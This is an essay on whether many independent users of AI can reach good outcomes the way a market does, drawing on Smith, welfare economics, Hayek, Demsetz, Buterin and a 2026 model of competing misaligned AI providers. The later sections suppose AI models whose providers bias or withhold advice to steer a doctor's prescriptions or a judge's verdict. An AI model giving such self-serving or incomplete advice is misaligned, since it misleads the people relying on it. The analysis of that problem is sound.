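# Can many independent users of AI produce good outcomes the way a market does?

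## What the market comparison claims

Decentralized use of AI means that many people and organizations each decide how to use it, with no one directing the whole. Many people expect this to turn out well for the same reason that a city gets its bread without a central plan. This comparison comes from economics, so its worth depends on what economists have shown about markets and how closely the use of AI resembles the markets they had in mind.

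A user is a person or organization that uses AI for its own purposes. A provider is a company or group that trains AI models and supplies them to users. Many providers keep their models on their own computers and sell access, so they can change or withdraw a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) anyone can download. Anyone can then run or modify the model, and nobody can recall it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps on a user's behalf, such as comparing suppliers, writing to two of them and placing an order.

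### Smith's invisible hand

The "invisible hand", the best-known phrase for unplanned good results, comes from a fairly narrow argument by the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith was arguing against tariffs and bans on imports, and had to consider where merchants would put their money if the law left them alone. He thought that at equal or nearly equal profits, a merchant prefers the home trade because he can keep his capital in sight, knows better whom to trust, and knows the courts if someone cheats him. A merchant in Amsterdam who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon will even bring part of it through Amsterdam, and pay to load and unload it twice, because he is uneasy when it is far away. A merchant who has chosen the home trade then looks for the product of greatest value, since his profit depends on that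 value. Each merchant "intends only his own gain", but is "led by an invisible hand" to raise the revenue of his society.

Smith wrote that the merchant "frequently", not always, serves the public better by serving himself. He then argued that each person, in his own local situation, can judge far better than a statesman where his capital will do the most good. That argument has lasted better than the one about home trade, and Friedrich Hayek later made it the center of his case against central planning.

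The other passage, in Smith's earlier book *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), is about how food and other necessities are distributed. A proud landlord looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest himself. But he can eat no more than a peasant can, so the rest goes to the people who cook for him, maintain his palace and make his trinkets. Smith says an invisible hand thus leads the rich to distribute necessities nearly as they would have been distributed if the land had been divided equally. This is a much bolder claim than the one about merchants, and it holds only as long as the landlord needs those people's labor.

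Neither passage states a general law that self-interest serves the public. Kennedy (2009), in *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, argues that economists reinvented the metaphor from the 1930s onwards, some to support mathematical models of capitalism and others the idea of spontaneous order. Klein (2009), in *In Adam Smith's Invisible Hands*, replies that Smith's uses of the phrase can be reconciled and that it can properly stand for "the comparative merit of liberty", whatever Smith intended. Kennedy seems right about the history, but that settles little about markets. Klein's word "comparative" is more useful, because it makes the claim about how liberty compares with its alternatives.

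Smith also made exceptions. In Book II of *The Wealth of Nations*, he proposed that no bank issue a note below five pounds. Some banks issued notes for as little as sixpence, which let people with no real credit become bankers, and when they went bankrupt the loss fell on the poor who held their notes. Smith granted that the restriction interfered with natural liberty, since the banker wanted to issue the notes and his neighbors were willing to take them. He compared it to the law that makes builders put up party walls to stop fire from spreading, and wrote that governments of every kind ought to restrain the liberty of a few where it "might endanger the security of the whole society".

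### The first welfare theorem

The modern, exact version of the general claim is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Its standard for outcomes is Pareto efficiency, which means that no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose two people, A and B, have ten loaves between them and each always wants more bread. If A has all ten, the outcome is efficient, because any loaf for B has to come from A. Five loaves each is also efficient. If each has four and two go stale, the outcome is inefficient, because handing out the last two would help somebody at nobody's expense. B would still much rather have four loaves in the inefficient outcome than none in the efficient one. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, describes a dictator who consumes everything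 except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. That arrangement is efficient as long as nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Hammond treats efficiency as necessary for an acceptable outcome but clearly not sufficient.

According to the theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. "Competitive" means that everyone takes prices as given, because no buyer or seller is large enough to move them. "Equilibrium" means that at those prices, each person chooses the best bundle they can afford, each firm chooses its most profitable plan, and supply equals demand for every good. This is a substantive result. *Welfare Economics* (1987), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, points out that if people made economic decisions by throwing darts, their chance of reaching an efficient outcome would be zero.

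The same entry has a short proof for an economy made up only of firms, and it is worth following because it shows where the conditions do their work. Write $p$ for the list of prices, all positive, and $y_k$ for firm $k$'s plan, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, so that $p \cdot y_k$ is the firm's profit. Suppose the equilibrium were inefficient. Then some other set of feasible plans $z_k$ would give the economy more of at least one good (or use less of an input) and do no worse on the rest. At positive prices the total value of those plans would be higher:

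$$p \cdot \sum_k z_k > p \cdot \sum_k y_k$$

But if total profit is higher, at least one firm must earn more under $z_k$ than under $y_k$. That firm passed up a more profitable plan, which contradicts the assumption that it was maximizing profit.

The argument fails if there are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision and that no price reflects. The standard example is a factory whose smoke damages another factory downwind. If the downwind firm could reach its better plan only if the upwind firm cut its smoke, that plan was never available to it, and the contradiction disappears. Markets must also be complete, meaning that every good that matters has a price, including goods for delivery at a later date or only if some event occurs. Anything without a price is missing from $p$, and nobody has a reason to economize on it. Market power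 affects a different step of the argument, because a firm that can raise its price by selling less will not choose the plan that is most profitable at the going price. People also need good information, since a buyer who cannot tell a sound product from a bad one may not be buying the bundle he prefers.

Economists disagree about how demanding the theorem's assumptions are. Hammond calls them extraordinarily weak, while Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007), a post on an economics blog, calls them reasonably strong. They differ mostly in what they count as an assumption. Hammond takes complete markets in competitive equilibrium as given, and then needs only the mild condition that for every consumer there is always some small change he would prefer. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting markets that are complete, competitive and in equilibrium,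 and the theorem does not explain how an economy reaches equilibrium. One of the most common objections in *Welfare Economics* is that the model holds tastes, technology and the people in the economy fixed, when all of them keep changing. This objection is stronger than usual for AI, because providers replace their models within months.

No real market fully meets the theorem's conditions, but that alone doesn't prove that real markets are inefficient, because the theorem shows only that the conditions are enough for efficiency. The Marginal Revolution post attributes the mistaken inference to an economist, Rodrik, and rightly objects to it. However, Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, competitive equilibria are in general inefficient, even compared only with what a government could do with the same limited information.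 Their result doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether an actual government would find the improvement.

### When one condition fails

Meeting more of the theorem's conditions doesn't always improve the outcome when others remain unmet. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956, and the result is known as the theory of the second best. Suppose a monopolist whose factory pollutes makes 60 units, competing firms would make 100, and the best quantity, once the smoke is counted, is 70. Breaking up the monopoly restores one of the conditions but moves output further from the best quantity. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, writes that the effect of any single policy change depends on the circumstances in which it occurs. He was answering the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argued that when policymakers can reach neither the ideal nor the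 second best, they generally do well to satisfy the ideal conditions piecemeal. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article first published in the *Cato Journal*, rejects the whole approach and dismisses the theory as a blackboard demonstration that cannot help with public questions. The theory is rarely enough to choose a policy by, but it does rule out assuming that restoring one condition is an improvement. For example, stronger competition between AI providers makes AI cheaper for everybody, including people whose uses harm others, so it can't count as an improvement until someone has looked at those uses.

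### Three mechanisms under one name

People who expect AI use to work "like a market" usually expect not just the theorem's result, but also that mistakes will cancel out and bad products will disappear. The theorem covers neither of these, because it assumes that every person and firm already chooses the best available option. The everyday claim conflates three mechanisms, each with its own requirements.

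Prices carry information to people who don't have it firsthand. When a wheat harvest fails, flour becomes more expensive, and bakers use less of it even if they don't know why. This works only if the price includes the relevant costs and is free to move, and the person deciding is the one who pays. Much AI use meets these conditions poorly. A user pays a provider for access at a price that depends mainly on computing costs and competition between providers, so the price is about the same whether the user drafts a thank-you letter or overwhelms a court with frivolous claims.

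Averaging cancels independent mistakes. If a hundred people each misjudge a quantity by about 50 units, independently and with no shared bias, their average is off by only about $50/\sqrt{100} = 5$ units. This helps only when the outcome depends on the total or the average. A baker is fine if half his customers buy too much bread and half too little, because his sales depend on the total. But if a hospital overtreats one patient and undertreats the next, it harms both, even if the average amount of treatment is right. Many decisions that people make with AI are like the hospital's, in that one person's mistake doesn't offset another's.

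Markets weed out failures by selection. Bakeries that sell bad bread lose customers and close, while new bakers copy the ones that last. Nobody has to understand why a recipe works. But this produces good outcomes only if firms differ from one another, customers can recognize a failure and leave, and the failure closes the firm without doing serious damage to others. Whatever keeps a firm in business must also be something customers are glad of on reflection. Selection favors what people copy, buy and keep, which may not do them much good.

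### The argument for AI

With these pieces in hand, the case for leaving AI to its users can be put as six premises.

1. **Users know their own situation.** They can tell better than an outsider which tasks to give to AI and whether the results serve them.
2. **Costs fall on those who choose, or carry a price.** Where a use of AI harms other people, something (bargaining, liability, a tax) brings the cost back to the user or provider who caused it.
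3. **Providers compete and users can judge them.** A user can leave a poor model for a better one, and can tell which is which.
4. **Mistakes are visible and independent.** People notice when AI has led them wrong, and they do not all go wrong in the same way at the same time.
5. **No mistake is too large or lasting to correct.** After the worst thing any one user or provider does, the others are still in a position to learn from it.
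6. **Influence stays spread out.** No provider, user or small group gains enough power to set the terms for everyone else.

If all six premises hold, decentralized use should produce results that are hard to improve on for everyone at once, and these results should get better as people learn. But they need not be fair. Users start with very different amounts of money and skill, and all six premises could hold even if AI mostly serves the rich, just as A's ten loaves satisfied Pareto's standard.

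Some uses of AI plausibly meet every premise. A bakery owner who asks an AI model how much flour to order knows her trade, pays for her own waste and can switch to another model next week. If the forecast is bad, she finds out by closing time and is left with some stale bread, but her rivals are no worse off. If every bakery in the region follows the same model, the fourth premise no longer holds, because one faulty forecast can leave the whole region short of bread on the same day, even though her knowledge and incentives are unchanged.

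The premises come from different places. Those about users' knowledge, costs and competition closely resemble the theorem's conditions. The one about knowledge also carries a value judgment. Hammond points out that economists assume "consumer sovereignty", the view that what people choose is what is good for them, and that most governments already reject it for narcotics and for children's schooling. The premise that mistakes are visible and independent comes from averaging and selection. The premise that mistakes can be corrected has no counterpart in the theorem, whose model contains no mistakes, and is closer to Smith's party walls. The premise that influence is spread out is partly the condition that nobody has market power. It also includes the assumption that winners do not use their gains to rewrite the rules, which the theorem takes as given.

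The premises can also conflict. Open-weight models help competition and help spread influence, because no provider can cut off a user who already has a copy. But they also make correction harder, because a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw can't take the copies back.

If a premise of the market comparison fails, that alone doesn't justify central control, which has premises of its own. A central authority would need to know what millions of users know about their own tasks, and its rules would have to leave individuals and firms with good incentives. *Welfare Economics* lists information and incentives among the main theoretical problems of command economies, where planners would have needed "superhuman quantities of information".

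## Scattered knowledge and the case against a central planner

The best argument for leaving AI to its users is that nobody else knows enough to decide for them. Hayek made the general version of this argument during a long dispute about whether a socialist economy could work. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no real prices, so planners could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek answered that the board would never have that information.

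### Hayek's argument

Hayek argued that the facts about what people want and what resources exist are scattered among separate people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory. If one mind had all these facts, he granted, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. Since everybody who runs a business plans, he saw the dispute as being over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately. He thought the answer depends mainly on which system makes fuller use of what people already know.

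Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge. He was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place": that a machine is standing idle, that a supplier has surplus stock, that a cargo steamer is about to sail half empty. A shipper who earns a living by filling such steamers relies on facts that become worthless once the ship has left. This knowledge is also hard to send to a planner. To compile statistics, an office has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

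Some economists concluded from the steadiness of economic totals that there was little to decide from day to day. Hayek replied that the totals stay steady because people keep adjusting, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. He expressly denied that the law of large numbers explains the steadiness. His argument therefore relies on people noticing and reacting to changes, and hardly at all on independent mistakes averaging out.

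The person on the spot still lacks information about everyone else. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a new use for tin turns up, or a source of supply disappears, and the price rises by a fifth. A cannery that can switch to glass jars for a little extra does so, while a solder maker with no substitute pays the higher price. Nobody has to ask either firm how badly it needs tin, whereas a planner would have to ask and would have good reason to doubt the answers. The cannery's switch then makes glass scarcer, so the effects spread to substitutes for tin and to substitutes for those, though hardly anyone knows the original cause.

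Hayek called this a "marvel", but he claimed only that people "move in the right direction", and thought the adjustments were probably never perfect.

### What an authority over AI would have to know

Suppose a clinic manager is deciding whether an AI model should draft discharge letters. She knows which of her doctors really read a draft before signing it, which patients are likely to misread a sentence about dosage, and that she is two secretaries short until March. An authority making this decision for every clinic would need such facts from each one, and would have to collect them again whenever the staff changed or a provider replaced the model. Hayek's argument fits this case at least as well as it fits his own example of tin, because people are still finding out what AI is good for and nobody has a list of worthwhile uses for an authority to work through.

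But the manager doesn't know how often the model invents a dosage, and one clinic sends too few letters to measure a rare error. A laboratory that tests the model on a hundred thousand letters can measure it. This error rate is much closer to what Hayek called scientific knowledge, which he was willing to leave to experts. His argument supports letting users decide how to use AI, but it gives no reason to make them test the models themselves.

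How much local knowledge an authority needs also depends on what it is trying to do. Banning a few uses of AI takes far less than deciding who uses it for what, which takes nearly all the local knowledge there is. An official can decide that no model should help anyone make a virus more contagious without knowing anything about a clinic's staffing. Local knowledge becomes important again in borderline cases, where a vaccine researcher may have good reasons for a request that looks alarming, but judging those cases is a much smaller problem than running everyone's AI use.

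Hayek wrote that leaving decisions to the person on the spot solves only part of the problem, and he relied on prices for the rest. The price of access to AI does help allocate computing power among users. If data centers are full and the price rises, people give up the uses they value least. But the price is about the same for harmless and harmful uses, so it does little else. Hayek's account of local knowledge therefore supports decentralized use of AI much more than his account of prices does.

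### Whether AI could do the planner's job

One could object that Hayek was writing about planners who had telephones and filing cabinets, not AI. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) work out what changes if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. They model a firm with a headquarters and two managers, who each run, say, a café, to determine who should own the cafés.

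Ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything. A manager may spend months learning what her neighborhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort well enough to pay her for it. If she owns the café, she could leave the chain and still profit from what she learned. This gives her a stronger bargaining position when she and headquarters divide the proceeds, so she puts in more effort. If headquarters owns the café, she loses that option, but headquarters can run the two cafés as one system.

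Let $\lambda$ (at least 1) be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) be the share of that value she could produce alone, compared with what she and headquarters could produce with her café only. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them their average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to $\lambda/6$ if headquarters owns the cafés, and to $1/6 + \alpha/2$ if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

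$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive as the owner, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. With $\alpha = 0.2$, joint direction has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

In Hayek's case, the manager can't pass her knowledge on to headquarters. In the model, a café is then worth nothing without the manager who knows its customers. When headquarters bargains with one manager alone, owning the other café adds nothing, so that bargain no longer includes a gain from coordination. Central ownership takes away the manager's fallback without giving anyone a stronger incentive, so local ownership is better. But if AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's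 example is Walmart, where a head office with detailed sales data may now know more than a local shopkeeper about who is loyal to peppermint ice cream.

Headquarters might have all the data and still be unable to digest it. If there are $N$ similar cafés and headquarters can process only $K$ of them, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With 100 cafés and $\alpha = 0.2$, coordination would have to make effort about twelve times as valuable if there is capacity for ten, but only about 1.2 times as valuable if there is capacity for all 100. AI raises $K$, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less discretion for local managers.

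Most of their evidence comes from older technology, so it does not test what AI will do. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each store should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. This is a clear case of information technology moving decisions from stores to headquarters. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but this is weaker evidence because retailers also grow for other reasons, such as buying power.

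Even if the predictions are right, the result would not be central planning. A cookie chain that moves decisions from its stores to its head office still buys flour at a price it doesn't set, and can still lose customers to other chains. The managers in the model also agree to the ownership arrangement in advance, whereas citizens can't opt out of a national planner.

AI can also move knowledge outward from the center. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, decentralization may become feasible where it wasn't before, though they expect the center to keep its advantage where the parts depend heavily on each other. The clinic manager, for example, can use an AI model for general medical and legal knowledge that she once needed a head office to provide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list exceptions that favor local decisions: rare cases with little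 data, reactions needed before a message could reach the center, and matters that people want a human to decide. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but allow that local decisions may do better in periods of turbulence. This last exception could be large because AI itself causes turbulence, and a planner with AI would have to predict an economy full of people who also have AI.

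In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu criticizes "AI socialism", the hope that AI will let planners compute the best allocation, as a superficial answer to Hayek. His best reason concerns power, since better information helps a planner do whatever the planner is trying to do. Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as possible. Acemoglu also argues that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with knowledge that by its nature can't enter into statistics. This argument seems weaker, because Hayek's complaint was that statistics leave out detail, and a model that reads a clinic's letters and messages directly may keep that detail. But the model can't read knowledge that doesn't exist yet because nobody has tried the thing in question.

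Acemoglu worries more that markets will cause the centralization. He named Google and Microsoft, and imagined much of humanity getting its information from the same model. The leading companies have changed since then, but Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) still describes AI as growing into ever larger data centers that few can afford. Acemoglu, like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, sees decisions moving to large companies without any government planning it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, decisions move because centralizing them raises output, and their chapter discusses the political dangers separately. Acemoglu thinks the harms are serious enough that keeping decisions dispersed may require regulation, which people who cite Hayek usually see as the threat.

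### Two defenses of decentralized AI

The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* applies Hayek's argument to AI almost unchanged. It argues that the most valuable knowledge is tacit, like a diplomat's ability to read a room. No central authority, human or AI, could collect this knowledge, because people hold it as habit and often can't put it into words. The essay calls central planning "epistemologically impossible" and says supercomputers would not have ended the Soviet bread lines.

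The word "impossible" overstates the case against a central planner. The cookie chain took over baking decisions that must once have seemed a matter of feel, and a planner needs only enough knowledge to do better than the alternative. The essay's stronger argument is that many separate projects can try more things than one central project can, and users leave the ones that fail. This holds however well machines learn to read people, because even perfect data on today's uses of AI would not include the uses nobody has tried. Like any argument from selection, it depends on users being able to recognize a failure and recover from it.

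The Cosmos Institute also warns of a danger to its own case, that people who simply accept AI's suggestions for their next action, job or relationship will gradually lose the capacity to judge for themselves. A shopkeeper who follows every recommendation no longer adds what he knows about his customers. Millions of users could each be formally free to decide, yet their choices would reflect very little local knowledge.

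Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, is more concerned with power than with knowledge. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he recalls a Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor far away. Even despots used to have limited attention, which left people some freedom, and he fears that AI removes this limit. If OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500 might control a whole country with similar tools. In the café model, the same increase in $K$ that lets headquarters coordinate more cafés also lets a bad government watch more people.

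Buterin thinks that maximizing profit will not by itself steer technology in the right direction, and he credits the recovery of the ozone layer to international agreements. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a funding program that divided money among projects based on many people's contributions. After a dispute over payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". He took this as a small example of a general problem, that crowds deal badly with harm, and notes that even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board.

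His alternative is "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that let people protect themselves without a powerful protector, such as better air filtering, faster vaccines and more secure software. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that decentralization without defense is unstable. If attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking power as the protector and keeping it. But central authorities are often a source of risk too, he argues, citing the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

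Buterin says that if very dangerous AI might be only five years away, he would start with legal liability, preferably for users, since they decide how to use the AI. If that were not enough, he would want the means to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One version would have industrial AI chips stop running unless three international bodies signed off every week. Although a global off switch is unusual in a program for decentralization, it is compatible with Hayek's argument, because the bodies holding it would not need to know what any particular user was doing. They would still have to make the difficult judgment of whether to stop everything.

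### Comparing real institutions

A regulator that keeps AI decentralized, or a body that holds an off switch, will have failings of its own. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticized economists who compare an existing market with an ideal and, when the market falls short, recommend that the government take over. He called this the "nirvana approach". His main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, so the government or some other nonprofit body should finance it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, compares the approach to a skating judge watching one of two skaters and then awarding the prize to the other.

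Demsetz named three mistakes that this approach invites. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is assuming, without examining the alternative, that it works. The "free lunch" fallacy is calling the absence of a market wasteful while ignoring what the market would cost to run. Arrow had complained that people could not insure against many risks, and Demsetz answered that going without insurance is no failure if it costs more to provide than it is worth. The "people could be different" fallacy is blaming the market for traits that people bring to every institution. Officials, for example, also avoid risk, especially the risk of losing an election.

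The same caution applies to AI when a premise of the market comparison fails. The staff of an office that licensed uses of AI would need to find out about the clinic's letters, and they would probably worry more about being blamed for one visible accident than for preventing a thousand useful letters.

Demsetz's point applies to markets and regulators alike, since the failure of one is not evidence for the other. It is therefore not a general defense of leaving things alone, though people sometimes use it as one. In a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he accepts an ideal as a yardstick as long as one measures all the practical alternatives against it. So it is still fair to ask how far decentralized use of AI falls short of the efficient outcome, provided that one asks the same about the regulator.

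The free-lunch argument can also go too far. The Fraser Institute describes the absence of many of Arrow's contracts as "a market success", because markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. By that reasoning almost any missing market is a success, since some cost always explains its absence. The reasoning is sound only if the people who could set up the market are the ones who would gain from it. People harmed by someone else's use of AI might gain a lot from a way to charge for the harm but be unable to create it. A change in the law can also lower the costs of setting up a market, and AI agents that bargain at low cost may do the same.

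There are usually more than two institutions to compare. For the clinic's letters, an independent laboratory could publish each model's error rate, a court could make the provider pay when an invented dosage hurts a patient, or an office could license every use in advance. Only the licensing office would need to know beforehand what every clinic manager knows. The laboratory would need to know only about the model, and the court would need only the facts of one case, after the harm had occurred.

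## When competition between imperfect AI systems serves the user

The case for AI depends heavily on its third premise, that providers compete and users can judge them, because few providers want exactly what their users want. A miller's wish for a high price does a bakery owner little harm if she can inspect the flour and buy elsewhere. Advice is harder to inspect than flour. People consult an AI model because it has information they lack, so they may not notice when its provider has biased the answers.

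Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can protect a user even when AI models are misaligned. Under one condition, she gets nearly as much from several misaligned models as from a perfectly aligned one, whose provider wants exactly what she wants.

### Several biased advisers

A user has to choose an action $a$, and the best choice depends on a fact $y$ that she doesn't know. Her utility $u(a,y)$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well things turn out for her. There are $k$ providers whose models have information about $y$. Each provider $i$ has its own utility $U_i(a,y)$, which also depends on what the user does. For example, a drug company that sponsors a medical model cares which drug the doctor prescribes.

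Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply given the model's information and the conversation so far. In practice, a provider does this by training a model and releasing it. The user knows the rules, perhaps from long experience, and decides how to question the models. She then updates her beliefs and takes the action that looks best. The providers foresee this when they choose their rules. Collina and colleagues ask how well the user does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.

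The condition is that there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative and summing to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and every state of the world

$$\left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Some weighted average of the providers' utilities must therefore come within $\varepsilon$ of the user's utility, apart from a constant added to the utility of every outcome. No single provider's utility has to be close to hers, and nobody has to know the weights.

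An example from the paper's appendix shows why this works. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. She gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. She can consult two models, either of which can tell her whether the defendant is guilty. One belongs to a prosecutor, who gets 2 points when she convicts a guilty defendant, 1 when she convicts an innocent one and nothing when she acquits. The other belongs to a defense attorney, who gets 2 points when she acquits an innocent defendant, 1 when she acquits a guilty one and nothing when she convicts. Both lawyers are badly biased, but their points always add up to the judge's. If either model reveals the truth, the judge gets 2 points, the prosecutor averages 4/3 and the attorney averages 2/3. If the judge averages less than 2, the lawyers' combined average is also less than 2, so at least one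 of them is getting less than he would if the truth were revealed. He would gain by having his model reveal it, so this is not an equilibrium. The general proof uses the same argument with a weighted sum of the providers' utilities. The error $\varepsilon$ enters twice, so the user may fall short by up to $2\varepsilon$.

The providers also have to take account of each other. Suppose each side designs its model as if the judge had no other adviser. The prosecutor's model gives her no information, since she would convict anyway. The attorney's model labels every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. That is the largest share of guilty defendants it can include and still have her acquit everyone it labels innocent, assuming she acquits when the odds are even. She then averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody without consulting either model.

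Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result. In the simplest, the user can question all the models before she acts. If she could learn which action is best from a perfectly aligned model, then in every equilibrium she comes within $2\varepsilon$ of what she would get with that model. This assumes that she draws the right conclusion from all the models' answers.

A second version requires less of her. In each round of conversation she reports her current estimate of every action's value, and at the end she is more likely to choose better actions but not certain to. She still does nearly as well as if she had all the models' information, if her information and theirs are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. This guarantee is extremely loose. To bring her estimates within 0.1 of the truth when there are only two actions, with a 5% chance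 of failure, the formulas in the proof require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

In the version closest to ordinary practice, the user tests the models, picks the one that serves her best and uses only that one. She again comes within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, and this proof needs no assumption about what each party knows. If she were doing worse than that, at least one provider would gain by winning her over with a better model.

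### A doctor and three drug companies

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults medical models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose three companies make drugs A, B and C, and each company's utility is the benefit to the patient, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Each company is badly biased. For example, A's maker would want the doctor to prescribe A even to a patient who would do 0.25 better on B. But each drug gets the bonus from only one of the three companies, so an equally weighted average of their utilities adds 0.1 to every drug, and the constant $c = -0.1$ removes it. The condition therefore holds with $\varepsilon = 0$, and in equilibrium the doctor does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

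If there is also a generic drug with no sponsor, the average still adds 0.1 to A, B and C but nothing to the generic. Other weights don't help, because they must sum to 1, so at least one brand keeps an average bonus of 0.1 or more. The best choice of $c$ offsets half of the 0.1 gap between the brands and the generic, which leaves $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The theorem then guarantees only that the doctor comes within 0.1 of the ideal.

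She may well do better than that. If she is about to prescribe A to a patient who would do 0.05 better on the generic, B's maker earns no bonus either way and would rather tell her. But competition exposes only the biases that rivals don't share. Suppose each company instead got a bonus of 0.1 from any brand-name prescription, perhaps because the three own shares in one another. The average is the same as before, but now no company would tell her, because it would gain 0.05 from the patient's health and lose its bonus of 0.1.

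The condition might also hold because providers all aim at the user's utility but miss it in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models are enough for these errors to average out. With ten actions and ten possible states, their formula gives about 415 models to reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, since this is a worst-case bound with equal weights. But no user has hundreds of serious providers to choose from, and the calculation assumes that the models err independently.

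### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages come closer to a user than single models do, using 1,000 short moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge like an ordinary person with common sense, supplied the user's ratings. The researchers reworded those instructions to create a hundred slightly different AI judges. The best weighted average of all hundred had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single judge. In a second test, on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, human viewers' average ratings stood in for the user, and the error was about 71% lower than the best single judge's. A plain average did poorly in both tests, and for films it was worse than the best single judge.

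The third test used real people's answers to American opinion surveys, from a dataset called OpinionQA, and nine language models' answers to the same questions. For each survey panel, they drew 50 respondents at random and tried to reconstruct each person's answers from the models' answers. The best combination of models with non-negative weights consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

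These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the theorem's condition holds. They measure average error, while the condition limits the error for every action in every state. (The version in which the user picks one model needs this limit only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under an aligned model.) More importantly, the results concern models' opinions about films and ethics, not their providers' interests. The doctor's problem is that a company earns money from her prescriptions, and giving the company's model a questionnaire would not measure that interest.

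Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one model, using small tables of made-up utilities and one table from the film ratings. Each of up to six providers starts with the rule it would choose if it were the only provider. The user picks the provider whose rule is best for her, and the others take turns changing their rules whenever a change would both win her over and leave them better off. Her utility never fell below the theorem's bound, though it sometimes equaled it. In most of the markets, adding a second provider was enough to help her considerably.

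The results so far cover a single user, or many users with identical goals. A follow-up by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, covers many users who want different things. If providers can give each user a different model, a similar condition protects every user. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, as with open-weight models, there are equilibria in which users learn almost nothing useful from the models. A provider may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. A stronger condition rules out these equilibria, but it fits the opinion surveys less well, with errors about 40% larger.

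### When users misjudge quality

The user in these theorems knows how well each model serves her. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 what can happen when buyers lack this knowledge. His example was used cars, where only the sellers know which ones are "lemons". Suppose a carefully checked AI model costs $8 a month to supply and is worth $10 to a user, while a careless one costs $3 and is worth $4. If half the models are careful and users can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of $7. Careful providers lose money at that price and leave. Users then realize only careless models remain and pay at most $4. Nobody can sell a careful model, even though a price of $9 would have benefited both user and provider. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can repair such markets, and a laboratory that publishes error rates would also repair them.

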